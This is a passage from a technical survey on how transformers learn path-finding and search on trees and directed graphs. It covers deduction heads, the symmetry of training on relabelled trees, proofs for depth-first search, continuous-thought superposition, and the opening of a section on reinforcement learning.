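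The construction needs only one layer partly because its input already holds each edge in a single column. An ordinary transformer receives the two ends of an edge as separate tokens and has to join them first. Maltoni and Ferrara saw this happen in a two-layer transformer trained on a related task, writing out chains of logical implications such as A→B, B→C. The first layer copied symbols to neighbouring positions, and the second matched the current symbol against the listed rules, with more than 99% of its attention on the right rule on average. The network trained on 3,072 of roughly 469 billion possible examples, so it could not have stored the answers. However, only about one run in five learned the task within 250 passes through the training data, and the researchers analysed those successful runs.

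In the network of Brinkmann and colleagues, which never writes the upward path, the first layer also joins the edges by copying each source name to the position of its target. They checked this with linear probes, which are simple classifiers that predict a fact from the network's internal vectors. A probe at the target's position identified the edge with an F1 score of 0.11 before the first layer and 1.00 after it. A score of 1 means no misses and no false alarms. The first layer also copies the goal to the last position, where the network will produce its answer.

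Each later layer moves one edge up the tree. Its attention head finds the edge that ends at the node most recently added to the last position, and adds that edge's source node. Brinkmann and colleagues call these heads deduction heads, and they perform the same operation as Yang and colleagues' construction. For goal 5 in the seven-node tree, layer 2 would add 7 and layer 3 would add 4. The last position would then hold the chain 5, 7, 4, which shows that 7 comes after 4 on the path to the goal. The six-layer network uses its first layer to join the edges and the other five to move up the tree, so it can cover five edges this way. The one-layer construction reuses the same weights for every step it writes, but here each further edge needs another layer.

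A probe can find information that the network never uses, so the researchers also intervened. If the head in layer 3 supplies the node two edges above the goal, swapping its output between any two trees with the same node in that position should not affect performance, even if the trees differ elsewhere. The researchers made swaps of this kind for each head, a method called causal scrubbing. For paths of up to five edges, the network kept close to 100% of its performance. This is strong evidence against stored routes, because a network that recognised particular trees should have done worse when part of its computation came from a different tree.

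Longer paths need an additional mechanism, and a tree of 16 nodes can have a path of 15 edges. Before the network has reached the goal in the prompt, it starts extra climbs from other nodes. It stores the resulting partial paths in what the researchers call register tokens, which are positions whose own tokens no longer matter, such as commas. In the last layers, it joins these partial paths to the main one. When Brinkmann and colleagues replaced the contents of the register tokens with those from another tree, performance was unaffected on paths of up to four edges, hardly changed on paths of five, and clearly fell on longer ones. The partial paths explain only part of the network's performance on long paths. The heads in layers 5 and 6 also raise the scores of the current node's children and lower those of leaves, which produces the informed guesses mentioned earlier. These guesses often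 succeed because long paths in these trees have few forks.

So the network contains a rule for following edges over a limited distance, a partly understood extension of that rule, and a heuristic. Every training and test tree had 16 nodes, so the experiment cannot show whether the attention would stay sharp on larger trees. The edge lists were in random order during training, but the detailed analysis covers only prompts that list the edges from the leaves upwards. Brinkmann and colleagues report preliminary signs that the network uses similar mechanisms for other orders, with different register tokens.

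Maltoni and Ferrara repeated the experiment and found two problems in the original code. The code measured accuracy per token, so the 99.7% may not be the share of complete paths the network got right, although the original paper describes it that way. The tree generator also had a bias that a network could exploit. Maltoni and Ferrara corrected both problems and used one token per node name instead of separate tokens for parents and children. Their network then got 99.9% of complete paths right, and they report that the original findings held.

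On some kinds of graph, transformers learn a different method from climbing one level per layer. In *Transformers Struggle to Learn to Search*, Saparov, Kim and He (2024) trained small transformers on directed graphs without loops, where a node can have several parents. The transformers built up the set of nodes reachable from each node, working on all nodes at once and merging these sets from layer to layer. Merging can double the distance covered with each layer, so in principle six layers would be enough for 15 edges.

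It is also unclear how much of this carries over to large language models. *How Transformers Solve Propositional Logic Problems* (2024) used interventions to trace reasoning circuits in the pretrained models Mistral-7B and Gemma-2-9B on a logic puzzle that requires some planning. Maltoni and Ferrara point out that studies of pretrained models usually involve only one or two reasoning steps and often cannot rule out that the model is using a sophisticated shortcut.

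## How training on relabelled trees produces the rule

The edge-following weights exist for every tree, but training still has to find them. Yang and colleagues prove that gradient descent starting from zero finds them if the training data contain every labelling of one tree shape.

### One shape, 10³⁰ questions

Each tree is a perfect binary tree of depth m, with m at least 3 and N = 2^(m+1) − 1 nodes. For each training example, a generator draws N different names from a set of S names, places them on the tree at random and picks one leaf as the goal. The loss is half the squared distance between the network's output column and the correct column, summed over the m steps of the path and averaged over all trees. During training, the network receives the correct earlier steps as input even where its own output was wrong, but at test time it has to continue from its own outputs.

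With depth 4 and 31 names, every name appears in every tree. The names can be placed in 31! ways, but swapping the two children of any of the 15 inner nodes gives the same tree, so there are 31!/2¹⁵, or about 2.5 × 10²⁹, different labelled trees. Each has 16 possible goals, which makes about 4 × 10³⁰ different questions. The network's only trained matrix, B, has 31 × 31 = 961 entries, far too few to store a table of answers. A million training steps with 256 questions each would cover less than one part in 10²² of the questions.

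The network learns from one shape but from an enormous number of labelled graphs. This result is therefore no evidence that a handful of labelled graphs would be enough.

### Why training moves only two numbers

Let H = AᵀBA, the table of match scores between names. Training starts from H = 0 and has to bring H close to αI, with a large α.

Take any permutation of the names, and let P be the matrix that carries it out. If we apply the permutation to every training tree, we get the same collection back, because the collection already contains every labelling. Reordering the rows and columns of H in the same way therefore leaves the loss L unchanged:

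L(PHPᵀ) = L(H)

The gradient G has a matching property:

G(PHPᵀ) = P G(H) Pᵀ

If H is unchanged by every reordering, then so is its gradient, and so is the table after the next update. The zero table is unchanged by every reordering, so every later table is too.

Very few tables have this property. Some permutation carries any given name to any other, so all the diagonal entries must be equal. Some permutation also carries any pair of different names to any other such pair, so all the off-diagonal entries must be equal. With J for the matrix of all ones, this gives

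H = aI + b(J − I)

Training could adjust 961 weights, but it only ever changes two values, the score a of a name with itself and the score b of a name with any other name.

The argument depends on the embeddings, because gradient descent updates B and not H. Written in terms of H, one update with learning rate η is

change in H = −η (AᵀA) G (AᵀA)

If the embeddings are orthonormal (of length one and at right angles to each other), AᵀA is the identity and the update is −ηG. Otherwise, names with similar embeddings would change each other's scores, and the names would generally no longer be interchangeable, even with symmetric data. Yang and colleagues assume orthonormal embeddings for their training theorems, which is a stronger condition than the construction needs.

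Ma and Sojoudi prove a similar result for a two-layer network that learns depth-first search from all relabellings of one graph. In their network, four trained matrices reduce to eight numbers. The symmetry also appears in the connectivity models of Ye and colleagues. *Agentic Transformers Provably Learn to Search via Reinforcement Learning* (2026) also trains on every labelling of perfect trees with k children per node.

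### Why the matching score grows

Symmetry alone does not say which way a and b move. For that, let o be the network's output at some step, v* the correct column and w* the attention weight on it. Raising the score of the correct column moves the output towards v*, so the derivative of the loss is

∂loss/∂score of v* = −w* ‖v* − o‖²

This is negative whenever the output is wrong, so gradient descent always raises the matching score. For a wrong column v with weight w, the derivative is

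∂loss/∂score of v = w (o − v*)·(v − o)

which can have either sign.

The seven-node tree from the opening example shows both cases. Suppose the current node is 5 and the network is untrained, so each of the eight columns has a weight of 1/8. With orthonormal embeddings, the formulas give these changes in score, per unit of learning rate:

| Column | Change in score |
|---|---|
| 7→5 (correct) | +0.195 |
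| 7→1 (the sibling's edge) | +0.070 |
| Each of the other four edges | −0.055 |
| Root marker and goal marker, each | −0.023 |

The sibling's edge gains because its parent slot holds 7, which is half of the right answer. If the network trained only on this labelled tree, it would begin by linking 5 with 1. Relabelling removes this link because node 1 is the sibling in only one in six of the labelled trees with goal 5. In the others it is elsewhere in the tree, and its score usually falls. Averaged over all these trees, the score for pairing 5 with 1 changes by −0.029, the same as for any other wrong name. The matching score rises almost seven times as fast as each mismatched score falls.

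Yang and colleagues divide the training run into two phases. In the first, the correct column gets at most half of the attention at the first step of a path. The matching score a rises throughout this phase, while b stays within a constant times (log N)/N of zero. In the second phase, a keeps rising and b slowly falls. This phase ends when the attention on the correct column reaches 1 − √(ε/2m), where ε is the target training error. For m = 4 and ε = 0.01, this is about 96.5%.

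Progress slows as the network improves, because the derivative contains the squared error. We can estimate the rate by keeping only the largest terms. Late in training, the error shrinks in proportion to e^(−2a), while a grows by about 2η × error / S per step. Together, these relations give

error after t steps ≈ S / (4ηt)

Halving the error takes about twice as many steps. The number of names, S, appears in the formula because each name is the current node in only one out of S trees at a given step. The score a grows without limit, roughly as half the logarithm of t.

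By this estimate, a tree with twice as many columns needs about four times as much training, because *a* must grow as fast as the logarithm of the number of columns.

### What the theorems guarantee

Theorems 3 and 4 of Yang and colleagues cover the task from goal to root, and Theorems 5 and 6 cover the two-stage task from root to goal. In the table, N′ is the number of nodes in an unseen test tree and m′ is the number of steps from its goal to its root. The training times omit constant factors.

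| | Steps to reach training error ε | Limit on the test error |
|---|---|---|
| Goal to root (Theorems 3 and 4) | (mS / ηε) × log(Nm/ε) | 4 × max(1, ((N′ + m′ − 1)/(N + m − 2))²) × (m′/m) × ε |
| Root to goal (Theorems 5 and 6) | (S/η) × (m/ε)^(3/2) × log(N/ε) | 4 × max(1, (N′/N)², ((N′ + 2m′ − 1)/(N + 2m − 1))²) × ε |

The test tree can have any shape, but its names must come from the same set of S names.

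Suppose there are 127 names, the training trees have 31 nodes and paths of length 4, and the test tree has 127 nodes and a path of length 10. The ratio in Theorem 4 is then 136/33, or about 4.1, and its square is about 17. Multiplying by 10/4 and by 4 gives a limit of about 170 times the training error.

A larger tree has more wrong columns, so up to 4.1 times as much attention can leak to them, and the loss squares this leak. The factor 10/4 accounts for the longer path, and the remaining factor of 4 allows for the blur that builds up when the network continues from its own outputs. For an unseen tree with the same size and path length as the training trees, the limit is slightly more than four times the training error.

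Further training can make ε as small as one likes, so the factor of 170 is not a serious limitation. For any given test tree, the theorem guarantees that enough training will make the network accurate on it. But for any fixed amount of training, there are larger trees that the guarantee does not cover, so the theorem does not show that one trained network is accurate on all trees.

The limit also applies only once ε is below a threshold that depends on the test tree. In this example, the condition in the proof puts the threshold below 0.0001, whereas an untrained network's error is almost 1 per step. By the rough estimate above, training with a learning rate of 1 would bring the error down to 0.0001 in about 300,000 steps. The theorem proves that training gets the error this low, but the explicit constants in its proof guarantee this only after about 560 million steps, so it is a poor guide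 to training time.

Theorem 5 needs stronger conditions: a large N, a learning rate of at most order 1/(mN), and an ε much smaller than 1/N. It also allows for slower progress. Ignoring logarithms, cutting the error to a hundredth takes 100 times as many steps under Theorem 3 and 1,000 times as many under Theorem 5.

For the same two trees, the formula in Theorem 6 gives a limit of about 67 times the training error. The formula has no factor for the longer path, so the harder task seems to transfer better. Adding up the proof's limits for the individual steps gives an extra factor of m′/m, which raises the limit to about 168 times the training error, close to the limit for the simpler task.

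In the two-stage network, the matching scores of both heads again grow throughout training. But the bonus that the path head should give to the prompt's edges during the climb first moves in the wrong direction, then reverses and ends at about a quarter of the matching strength. A likely reason is that the latest column in the network's own chain already shares a node with the next correct column, so attending to that chain lowers the error early in training. The original edges become more useful only once matching is sharper.

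### The experiments

Yang and colleagues also trained both networks, using random batches in place of the exact average over all trees.

| | Goal to root | Root to goal |
|---|---|---|
| Training trees | depth 4, 31 nodes | depth 3, 15 nodes |
| Available names | 31 | 25 |
| Learning rate | 1 | 0.2 |
| Trees per batch | 256 | 256 |

The test set had 1,024 random trees of various depths and sizes. Their nodes had between zero and three children, so most looked quite unlike the perfect binary trees in training. Training and test loss fell towards zero on both tasks. In the goal-to-root network, the tracked diagonal entries grew while the off-diagonal ones stayed small. The weights of the two-stage network also moved as the theory predicts, including the reversal in the stage bonus.

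These results are good evidence that the network transfers from one tree shape to others. They are weaker evidence about size, because only the root-to-goal test could include trees larger than those in training, and its limit was 25 nodes instead of 15. The paper reports losses, not the share of paths the network got entirely right.

### How much of the rule does training supply?

Yang and colleagues conclude that their transformer learns a rule for path-finding and does not memorise its training examples. The trained network does follow a rule in the sense used here, because its weights approach those of the construction. But the conclusion that it does not memorise is less informative, because this network has almost no means of memorising.

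The researchers fix the value matrices in advance, so every output is a column from the input or a mixture of such columns. Sharp attention can therefore never produce an edge that is missing from the prompt, whatever B contains. B compares only the name in a child slot with the name of the current node, so the network cannot use positions or count steps, which rules out the shortcut "parent, then root" from the opening example. The input format also joins the two ends of each edge in advance, so the network only has to learn which names match.

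Suppose we train the goal-to-root network on a single labelled tree, using each leaf as a goal, and the error goes to zero. At every node below the root, the weight on the correct column must approach one, so the node's score with itself must rise far above its score with every other name in the tree. This is what the rule requires, so the network has learned the rule for every name except the root's.

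The root's name is missing because training never requires the network to find the root's parent. In the opening example, the original tree has root 4, and the relabelled tree has the path 6, 4, 1. A network trained only on the original tree would step correctly from 6 to 4 and then fail, because its attention at 4 would still be uniform. Training on a second labelled tree with a different root would add the missing name.

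This goes beyond what Yang and colleagues prove, because their theorems do not cover training on a single labelled tree. If it is right, the main benefits of relabelling are that it trains their network equally on every name and makes training simple enough to analyse, since the architecture already prevents the network from storing routes.

An ordinary transformer can do more than compare names. The networks in the ALPINE experiments, for example, could store reachability in their value weights. If every example uses new names, such a network gains nothing from storing edges, but it can still memorise the shape, as was possible with the relabelled grids of Baumgartner and colleagues. Relabelling one shape can therefore be enough to produce the rule in a network that only compares names, but not in transformers in general.

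### How many labelled graphs are enough

The theorems use the exact gradient over all labellings, which nobody can compute directly for 10³⁰ questions. A random batch contains some names more often than others, so each step of training on such batches moves the weights slightly away from the two-number form. Whether this matters depends on whether the weights return to that form.

Networks trained on all symmetric versions of their data, such as every rotation of an image, need not have symmetric weights in general. In *Data Augmentation and Regularization for Learning Group Equivariance*, Nordenfors and Flinth (2025) prove, under some conditions on the loss and the architecture, that weights that start out symmetric stay symmetric under exact training. But small deviations can still grow. They therefore added a penalty on the asymmetric part of the weights and proved that a strong enough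 penalty moves the weights back towards symmetry. In a small test with rotated handwritten digits, networks with a very weak penalty drifted away from the symmetric form, while those with a moderate penalty stayed close to it.

As the tree network trains, the scores in column j of H affect the loss only when j is the current node, so the network learns each name almost separately. If a name falls behind, its error is larger than that of the others. Its matching score then grows faster, because the derivative contains the squared error, and this helps correct the lag. This suggests that how often each name comes up matters more than the number of trees. With 31 names, paths of four steps and 256 trees per batch, each name is the current node about 33 times per training step.

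Ma and Sojoudi measured how far the four matrices in their depth-first search network drifted from the symmetric form when trained on graphs of 16 nodes. With 128 random relabellings per step, two of the matrices moved far from it early in training, to a relative distance of up to 0.9, but later returned to within 0.0006. With at least 8,192 relabellings per step, the distance stayed below 0.03 throughout. The longer run with small batches lasted ten million steps and drew about 1.3 billion relabellings out of 2 × 10¹³, or 0.006%. So training needs to cover only a small fraction of the possible labellings, but these runs drew new ones at every step and cannot show how well a small fixed set would work.

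If the designer builds the symmetry into the weights, training on one labelling of a graph is enough. Ma and Sojoudi prove that, for weights of the symmetric form, the loss on any single relabelled copy equals the average over all copies. *To Augment or Not to Augment?* (2025) proves more generally that if a network respects a symmetry by design, gradient descent learns the same solution from asymmetric data as from the fully symmetric version. Further labellings would therefore not help someone who trains only the two numbers a and b in the tree network. Without such a constraint, asymmetric data will most likely not lead to a symmetric model, according to *Ensembles provably learn equivariance through data augmentation* (2024).

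Learning theory offers a rough figure for networks without built-in symmetry. Yang, Srebro and Li (2026), in *Tight Sample Complexity of Transformers*, prove that the number of chain-of-thought examples a transformer needs is at most of the order of

L W log((T + T′) W)

where L is the number of layers, W the number of weights, T the length of the input and T′ the number of steps the network writes. For one layer, 961 weights, 32 input columns and four steps, this comes to about 10,000 examples, before a constant factor and a division by the error rate one is willing to accept. The gap between 10,000 and 10³⁰ is so wide that the missing constant hardly matters. The result assumes hard attention, which picks the highest-scoring position outright, and it covers any weights that fit every step of the training examples, without asking whether gradient descent finds them. It also assumes that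 the test examples come from the same source as the training examples. For the tree network, that would mean new labellings of the same shape, so the figure says nothing about other shapes.

Experiments on in-context learning, where a model works out a new task from examples in its prompt, also suggest that models stop relying on memorisation long before the training data cover every case. *In-Context Learning Strategies Emerge Rationally* (2025) found in several settings that transformers switch from memorising their training tasks to a general solution as the number of different tasks grows. *Pretrain-Test Task Alignment Governs Generalization in In-Context Learning* (2025) found that this switch is sharp and that the point at which it occurs does not depend on the test tasks.

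*Distinct mechanisms underlying in-context learning in transformers* (2026) gives thresholds for memorising Markov chains, which are random sequences with fixed probabilities for moving from one state to the next. With more than about 256 different chains in training, the model could memorise only some of them, and an extrapolation suggests that it would memorise none beyond about 5,000. If labelled trees behave like these chains, an ordinary transformer might stop storing them after a few thousand. This comparison is very uncertain, because the threshold probably depends on the size of the model and how much it has to store for each task. A direct test would be to train ordinary transformers on 10, 100, 1,000 and more labelled copies of the same tree, then evaluate them on both new labellings and new shapes.

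## Searching graphs with branches, loops and dead ends

In a tree, climbing from the goal to the root avoids all choices. In a general directed graph, several edges can lead into a node, so working backwards can still require choices. Edges can also form loops, and some branches end without reaching the goal. A network that writes its search one node at a time has to choose a child, keep track of visited nodes to avoid loops, and turn back when a branch fails.

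Depth-first search handles branches, loops and dead ends with one rule. If the current node has an unvisited child, the search moves to it. Otherwise, it goes back to the current node's parent, which is the node from which it first reached the current one, even if other nodes also have edges to it. The search ends when it reaches the goal, or when it is back at the root and the root has no unvisited children.

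Here is a graph with root 1 and goal 5:

```
1 → 2 → 5
    ↓↑
    3 → 4
```

Nodes 2 and 3 form a loop, and node 4 is a dead end. If the search tries 3 before 5, it writes 1, 2, 3, 4, 3, 2, 5. Removing the detour through 3 and 4 leaves the route 1, 2, 5.

### Why one layer is not enough

In Ma and Sojoudi's prompts, each edge takes up three tokens: the source, the target and a marker. To find a child of node 2, the network must look for a target token that comes right after a 2. A single attention layer has trouble with this because the weight it gives a token depends only on that token, its position and the current token, and the target token does not yet contain its source. In the input to Yang and colleagues' one-layer network, the source and target are already joined.

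Ma and Sojoudi measure a transformer's size as heads × width × precision, where width is the length of the vectors and precision is the number of bits per entry. This is roughly how many bits one attention layer can deliver to a single position. They prove that a one-layer transformer needs a size of order M even to name a node's only child in every graph with M edges. A dense graph on N nodes has on the order of N² edges, so the size must grow like N². With two layers, N log N is enough for the whole search. All their proofs are computer-checked.

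The lower bound comes from a communication problem. Alice has M bits and Bob wants to know one of them, but Alice does not know which. If she can send only one message, it must contain on the order of M bits.

A one-layer transformer would let them do this as follows. They assign each bit to one edge and each edge to its own cell in a square grid. The edge's source gives the row. Each column has two possible target nodes, so the target gives both the column and the value of Alice's bit. To find the bit he wants, Bob changes the source of its edge to a special node q and uses the transformer to find q's child, which reveals the bit.

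In a single layer, each head's output at the last position is a sum of one term per token, divided by the total weight if the head uses a softmax. Each term depends only on its own token and the final token, which is always q. Alice can therefore add up the terms for her target tokens without knowing which edge Bob changed. She sends him this sum, along with her tokens' total weight if the head uses a softmax, and he adds the remaining terms. Her message is about heads × width × precision bits long, so that product must be at least of order M. The grid needs about three nodes per row, so 100 nodes are enough for 1,089 edges.

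The result concerns how much information a layer must carry, and does not show that two layers need fewer parameters or less time. Both designs have matrices with on the order of N² entries, and the prompt for a dense graph is also that long. The two-layer size is close to the minimum, because a network that must distinguish all 2^N possible sets of visited nodes needs on the order of N bits.

### One head goes forward, the other goes back

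The first layer of Ma and Sojoudi's construction copies each token into the position after it. Each edge's target token then also holds the source, and each node in the written trace also holds the node before it. This makes the edges and the network's past moves available to it as pairs.

The second layer has two heads. For each node v other than the current one, they compute

forward(v) = c₁ × (edge from the current node to v − visits to v)

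back(v) = c₂ × (moves from v to the current node − moves from the current node to v)

The edge term is 1 if the edge exists and 0 otherwise, and the other terms are counts over the trace. The network sets negative results to zero, adds the two results and moves to the node with the highest total. Because c₁ is larger than c₂, an unvisited child always has a higher total than the parent.

With c₁ = 2 and c₂ = 1, the search of the example graph goes like this:

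| Trace so far | Forward head | Backtracking head | Next node |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 scores 2 | nothing | 2 |
| 1, 2 | 3 and 5 score 2 | 1 scores 1 | 3 (or 5) |
| 1, 2, 3 | 4 scores 2 | 2 scores 1 | 4 |
| 1, 2, 3, 4 | nothing | 3 scores 1 | 3 |
| 1, 2, 3, 4, 3 | nothing | 2 scores 1 | 2 |
| 1, 2, 3, 4, 3, 2 | 5 scores 2 | 1 scores 1 | 5 |

In the third row, the loop is harmless because the edge 3→2 adds 2 points for node 2 and the earlier visit to node 2 subtracts them. In the fifth row, the search has moved from 3 to 4 and back, so the moves cancel and the backtracking head ignores node 4. Only the first arrival from node 2 has no matching departure, so the network can identify node 2 as the parent without keeping a separate list.

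The first layer's copies are slightly weaker than the originals, but with these values of c₁ and c₂, the construction still works if they lose up to a quarter of their strength. Unvisited children still score at least 1.5, the parent scores between 0.75 and 1, and every other node scores at most 0.25. The second layer uses linear attention, which adds up the raw scores without a softmax, so extra edges do not dilute its signal. The first layer uses a softmax, which must be sharper for longer inputs.

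*Chain-of-Thought Shows the Path to a Tree* (Dutta, Chakrabarty and Das, 2026) gives a separate construction of depth-first search in a transformer with two layers and two heads. Each head reads only the position with the highest score. The paper also constructs a transformer for Dijkstra's algorithm, which visits nodes in order of distance from the start and includes breadth-first search as a special case. Both are existence results, and the paper does not show that training finds either network.

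### Looking further ahead with more layers

Plain depth-first search chooses blindly among unvisited children. In the example it may pick 3 over 5, even though 5 is the goal. Ma and Sojoudi prove that a transformer with k layers, for k of at least 3, can look ahead by

L = 1 + 2^(k−3)

steps. At each node it first looks for an unvisited child that is at most L − 1 steps from the goal, and falls back on the ordinary rule if there is none. Three layers give L = 2, which is enough to go straight from 1 to 2 to 5. Four, five, six and seven layers give 3, 5, 9 and 17.

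The gain comes from merging sets of reachable nodes, as the transformers trained by Saparov and colleagues do. Each edge in the prompt stores the nodes reachable from each end within some number of steps. If a set covers r steps, a layer can extend it to 2r steps by adding the r-step sets of all its members.

This look-ahead has two drawbacks. The construction represents the sets as counts of paths and never resets the counts to one, so the numbers grow quickly. The proof allows for a precision that grows in proportion to 2^(k−3), about as fast as the look-ahead itself. Unlike a standard language model, the construction also needs unmasked attention, which lets a token read later tokens as well as earlier ones.

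Looking ahead does not guarantee a short route either. If u has edges to v and the goal, and v also has an edge to the goal, both children qualify, so the network may detour through v. Ma and Sojoudi calculate the worst case for a stricter rule that always chooses the child with the shortest remaining route through unvisited nodes. With 100 reachable nodes, the search can take 98 times as many moves as the shortest route when L = 1, 65 times as many when L = 2, and twice as many when L = 65 (nine layers). They do not show that their transformer can follow this stricter rule.

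### Training on a star with a tail

Ma and Sojoudi also prove that training can find the two-layer mechanism. All their training graphs have the same basic structure. A root leads through two more nodes to a hub, and the hub has K children that are dead ends. The goal is a separate node without edges, so the search cannot succeed and has to try every branch. The training trace enters the hub, visits each child in turn, returning to the hub after each one, and finally goes back to the node from which it entered the hub. With K = 8, the trace has 18 moves.

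Training averages over all relabellings of this skeleton, so the symmetry argument for relabelled trees applies and four trained matrices reduce to eight numbers. The skeleton is a tree, so training contains no loops. The network can still learn to handle them, because the forward head treats an edge that closes a loop like any other edge to a visited node. The hub has many such edges once the search has returned from some of its children.

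The training loss cannot reach zero. When the hub has several unvisited children, the trace names one, but the others are equally good and the network cannot know which comes next. For K = 8, this alone costs log(8!), or about 10.6, per trace. To measure generalisation, Ma and Sojoudi therefore use a loss that adds up the probabilities of all valid moves. They take the worst case over every directed graph on the same N nodes and every valid search trace. After training for time t with learning rate α, this loss is at most

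constant × (αt)^(−(N−1)/N)

once training has run long enough. The theorem is about gradient flow, the limit of gradient descent with very small steps.

Three of the learned quantities explain where this rate comes from. The child score is what the forward head adds for an edge out of the current node, and the visit penalty is what it subtracts for each earlier visit. Both grow like 2 log(αt). The parent score, which the backtracking head adds for the parent, grows like log(αt). The final softmax turns these scores into odds of roughly

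unvisited child : parent : any other node = (αt)² : αt : 1

up to constant factors. If there is an unvisited child, the parent is the main competitor and the error shrinks like 1/(αt). If there is none, the parent competes only with the remaining nodes, and the error again shrinks like 1/(αt). Training thus learns the order of priority along with the moves.

Returning to the root is slightly harder. Small background terms in the backtracking head cancel for all other nodes, but one remains for the root because the trace starts there. This term slowly becomes more negative, like −(1/N) log(αt), and training never includes a return to the root that could correct it. The root's odds therefore grow only like (αt)^((N−1)/N), which gives the exponent in the theorem.

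### The test on random graphs

Ma and Sojoudi also ran the eight-number version of the dynamics for much longer than the ten million steps of the full-matrix run described earlier. Both runs used N = 16 and K = 8. The test set had 64,325 search states from 300 random directed graphs, including graphs with loops and edges from a node to itself.

In the eight-number version, the child score grew as 1.99 log t, the visit penalty as 2.00 log t and the parent score as 1.00 log t, almost exactly as predicted. The loss fell with an exponent of −1.000 for moves to an unvisited child and for returns to a parent other than the root, and −0.9375 (−15/16) for returns to the root.

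The network learned some kinds of move much sooner than others. The table shows roughly when the highest-scoring node became a valid move in all test states of each kind. With a step size of 0.05, one unit of t is 20 training steps.

| Correct move | Test states | Always right from | Training steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Back to the parent | 24,610 | t ≈ 5 | 100 |
| To an unvisited child, no edge back to the parent | 34,090 | t ≈ 40 | 800 |
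| To an unvisited child, with an edge back to the parent | 5,625 | t ≈ 18,000 | 360,000 |

Node 3 in the example belongs to the slow group. It has an unvisited child, 4, and an edge back to its parent, 2. The parent gets points from both heads, because the backtracking head adds the parent score and the forward head adds the child score for the edge 3→2. The visit penalty should cancel the child score, as it does in the hand-built network, but in training the child score gets about 5 points ahead. This is probably because the child score depends on 16 matches of a name with itself, while the penalty depends on 240 pairs of different names, each of which comes up less often.

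The unvisited child outscores the parent only once the visit penalty exceeds the parent score, which happens eventually because the penalty grows twice as fast. At t = 500,000, an unvisited child scores about 22, an ordinary parent about 14 and a parent with such an edge about 18.6. The skeleton contains no edge back to a parent, so training never corrects this error directly. These states also had the highest loss throughout the experiment. The slower rate for returns to the root would dominate only if training ran for an impractically long time.

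### What training does not have to learn

The theorem depends on several choices that make the task easier. The first layer is fixed, so the network does not have to learn to join the two ends of an edge. The value and output matrices of the second layer are also fixed, so from the start of training the forward head adds children and subtracts visited nodes. The network only has to learn which tokens should count and how much. The final readout also holds the current node's score at zero.

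The starting values also matter: they are tiny but give the right matches a slight advantage. If they are all equal, the outcome depends on how the software treats a function with a kink at zero. Under the usual convention, the backtracking head would never switch on in exact arithmetic, but in practice rounding errors or random sampling are enough to switch it on.

Finally, N is fixed. Every node name has its own coordinate, and the constant in the bound depends on N. The theorem covers smaller graphs, which leave some nodes without edges, but not larger ones. Eight-number runs with N from 8 to 32 all matched the predicted exponent, but each value of N had its own run, so they do not test one network on graphs of different sizes.

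Without such help, transformers can fail to keep track of visited nodes. *Can Transformers Learn to Verify During Backtracking Search?* (Phua, Ribeiro and colleagues, 2026) trained transformers to write out the order in which a search visits a tree's nodes. They learned breadth-first search easily because the trace contained a queue of the nodes to visit next. They failed to learn depth-first search because they had to collect the visited children from many places in the trace before they could decide to turn back.

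On trees with one root and k leaves, the network's accuracy on the whole check fell roughly as r^k, where r is its accuracy at retrieving a single item. At 99% per item, for example, it would get the whole check right 96% of the time with four leaves and 53% of the time with 64. When Phua and colleagues listed the visited children next to each decision, depth-first search became as easy to learn as breadth-first search. In Ma and Sojoudi's network, the fixed value matrices collect this information by addition.

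### Keeping every branch open

A network that writes one node at a time has to commit to a branch. In a continuous chain of thought, the network feeds its raw output vector back as the next input without choosing a token. In the construction in *Reasoning by Superposition*, the vector after c steps is

thought c = (sum of the embeddings of all nodes within c steps of the root) / √(number of such nodes)

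At each step, attention selects every edge whose source is already in the mixture and adds its target. A feed-forward layer then removes noise and makes the weights equal again, which prevents the blurring that builds up in the tree-climbing network. In the example graph, the mixture starts with node 1, expands to nodes 1 and 2, and then to nodes 1, 2, 3 and 5. The goal appears after two steps, and the loop and the dead end do not slow the search. However, the network only picks between two candidate nodes and does not output the route.

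The number of steps is at most about the diameter of the graph. When the construction appeared in 2025, the best known method with written tokens and a fixed number of layers needed on the order of n² steps for n nodes. A depth-first trace in Ma and Sojoudi's format has at most 2n − 2 moves, so the advantage over it is smaller, but the diameter can still be far below n. In an experiment with routes of three or four steps, a two-layer network with continuous thoughts was almost perfect. With written steps, the same network scored about 75% and a 12-layer version scored 83%, compared with 50% for guessing.

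In the training analysis in *Emergence of Superposition*, a single number μ measures how strongly attention favours edges that leave the nodes reached so far. For any positive μ, each new thought adds exactly the nodes one step further out, in any directed graph. During training on one demonstrated path per graph, μ changes at a rate proportional to

d* − F(μ)

where d* is the number of edges from nodes already reached to the correct next node, and F(μ) is the average of this number over the network's current predictions. A larger μ favours nodes with many such edges. If some other node has more of them than the correct one, μ stops growing once the two terms are equal, which is why several branches stay open. If no node has more, μ grows without limit. It also does so if training rewards every reachable node equally.

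This proof's conditions are similar to those of Ma and Sojoudi. It assumes that the first layer already joins the edges, that earlier thoughts are perfect mixtures and that the attention is linear. A full two-layer transformer trained on relabelled graphs reached 96.2% accuracy, and its measured preference for edges at the boundary of the explored region levelled off as predicted. After the model was trained on up to two thoughts, the same preference appeared in the third and fourth. A later analysis, *Emergence of Frontier Superposition* (2026), uses gradient flow to derive the activation pattern that the original construction assumed.

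Pretrained language models may not learn to search this way. *The Illusion of Superposition?* (2026) found signs that a small network trained from scratch with continuous thoughts held several next steps in parallel, but models fine-tuned to use such thoughts did not reason step by step in them.

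## Learning to search from reward alone

Ma and Sojoudi's network learned depth-first search from written traces that showed a valid move at every step. Reinforcement learning provides no such examples. The network makes its own moves, and a reward at the end indicates only whether the result was right. In policy gradient, the basic method, each update follows the average over many attempts of

reward × ∇ log(probability of the moves)

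where ∇ is the gradient with respect to the weights. With a reward of 1 for success and 0 for failure, this makes all the moves of a successful attempt more likely, including the useless ones. A failed attempt contributes nothing. A network can therefore learn a search rule this way only if it sometimes succeeds by luck, and only if its successes include the situations that the rule has to cover.

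### A tree that the agent has to discover

*Agentic Transformers Provably Learn to Search via Reinforcement Learning* trains a transformer to search trees that the prompt does not show. The transformer acts as an agent, choosing moves and observing their results. Every inner node has k children, and one leaf is the goal. The agent starts at the root. At each node, it sees only the node's name and whether it is an inner node, a wrong leaf or the goal. It can go up to the parent or down to child 1, 2, …, k. An impossible move, or one it has already tried at that node, ends the attempt without a reward. Each attempt uses a new tree with random node names, so stored routes are useless.

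Suppose the seven-node tree from the opening example is hidden and the goal is 5. The agent might go from 4 down to 2, try 6, return to 2, try 3 and return to 2 again. Node 2 now has no untried children, so the agent has to go up to 4 and then down to 7.

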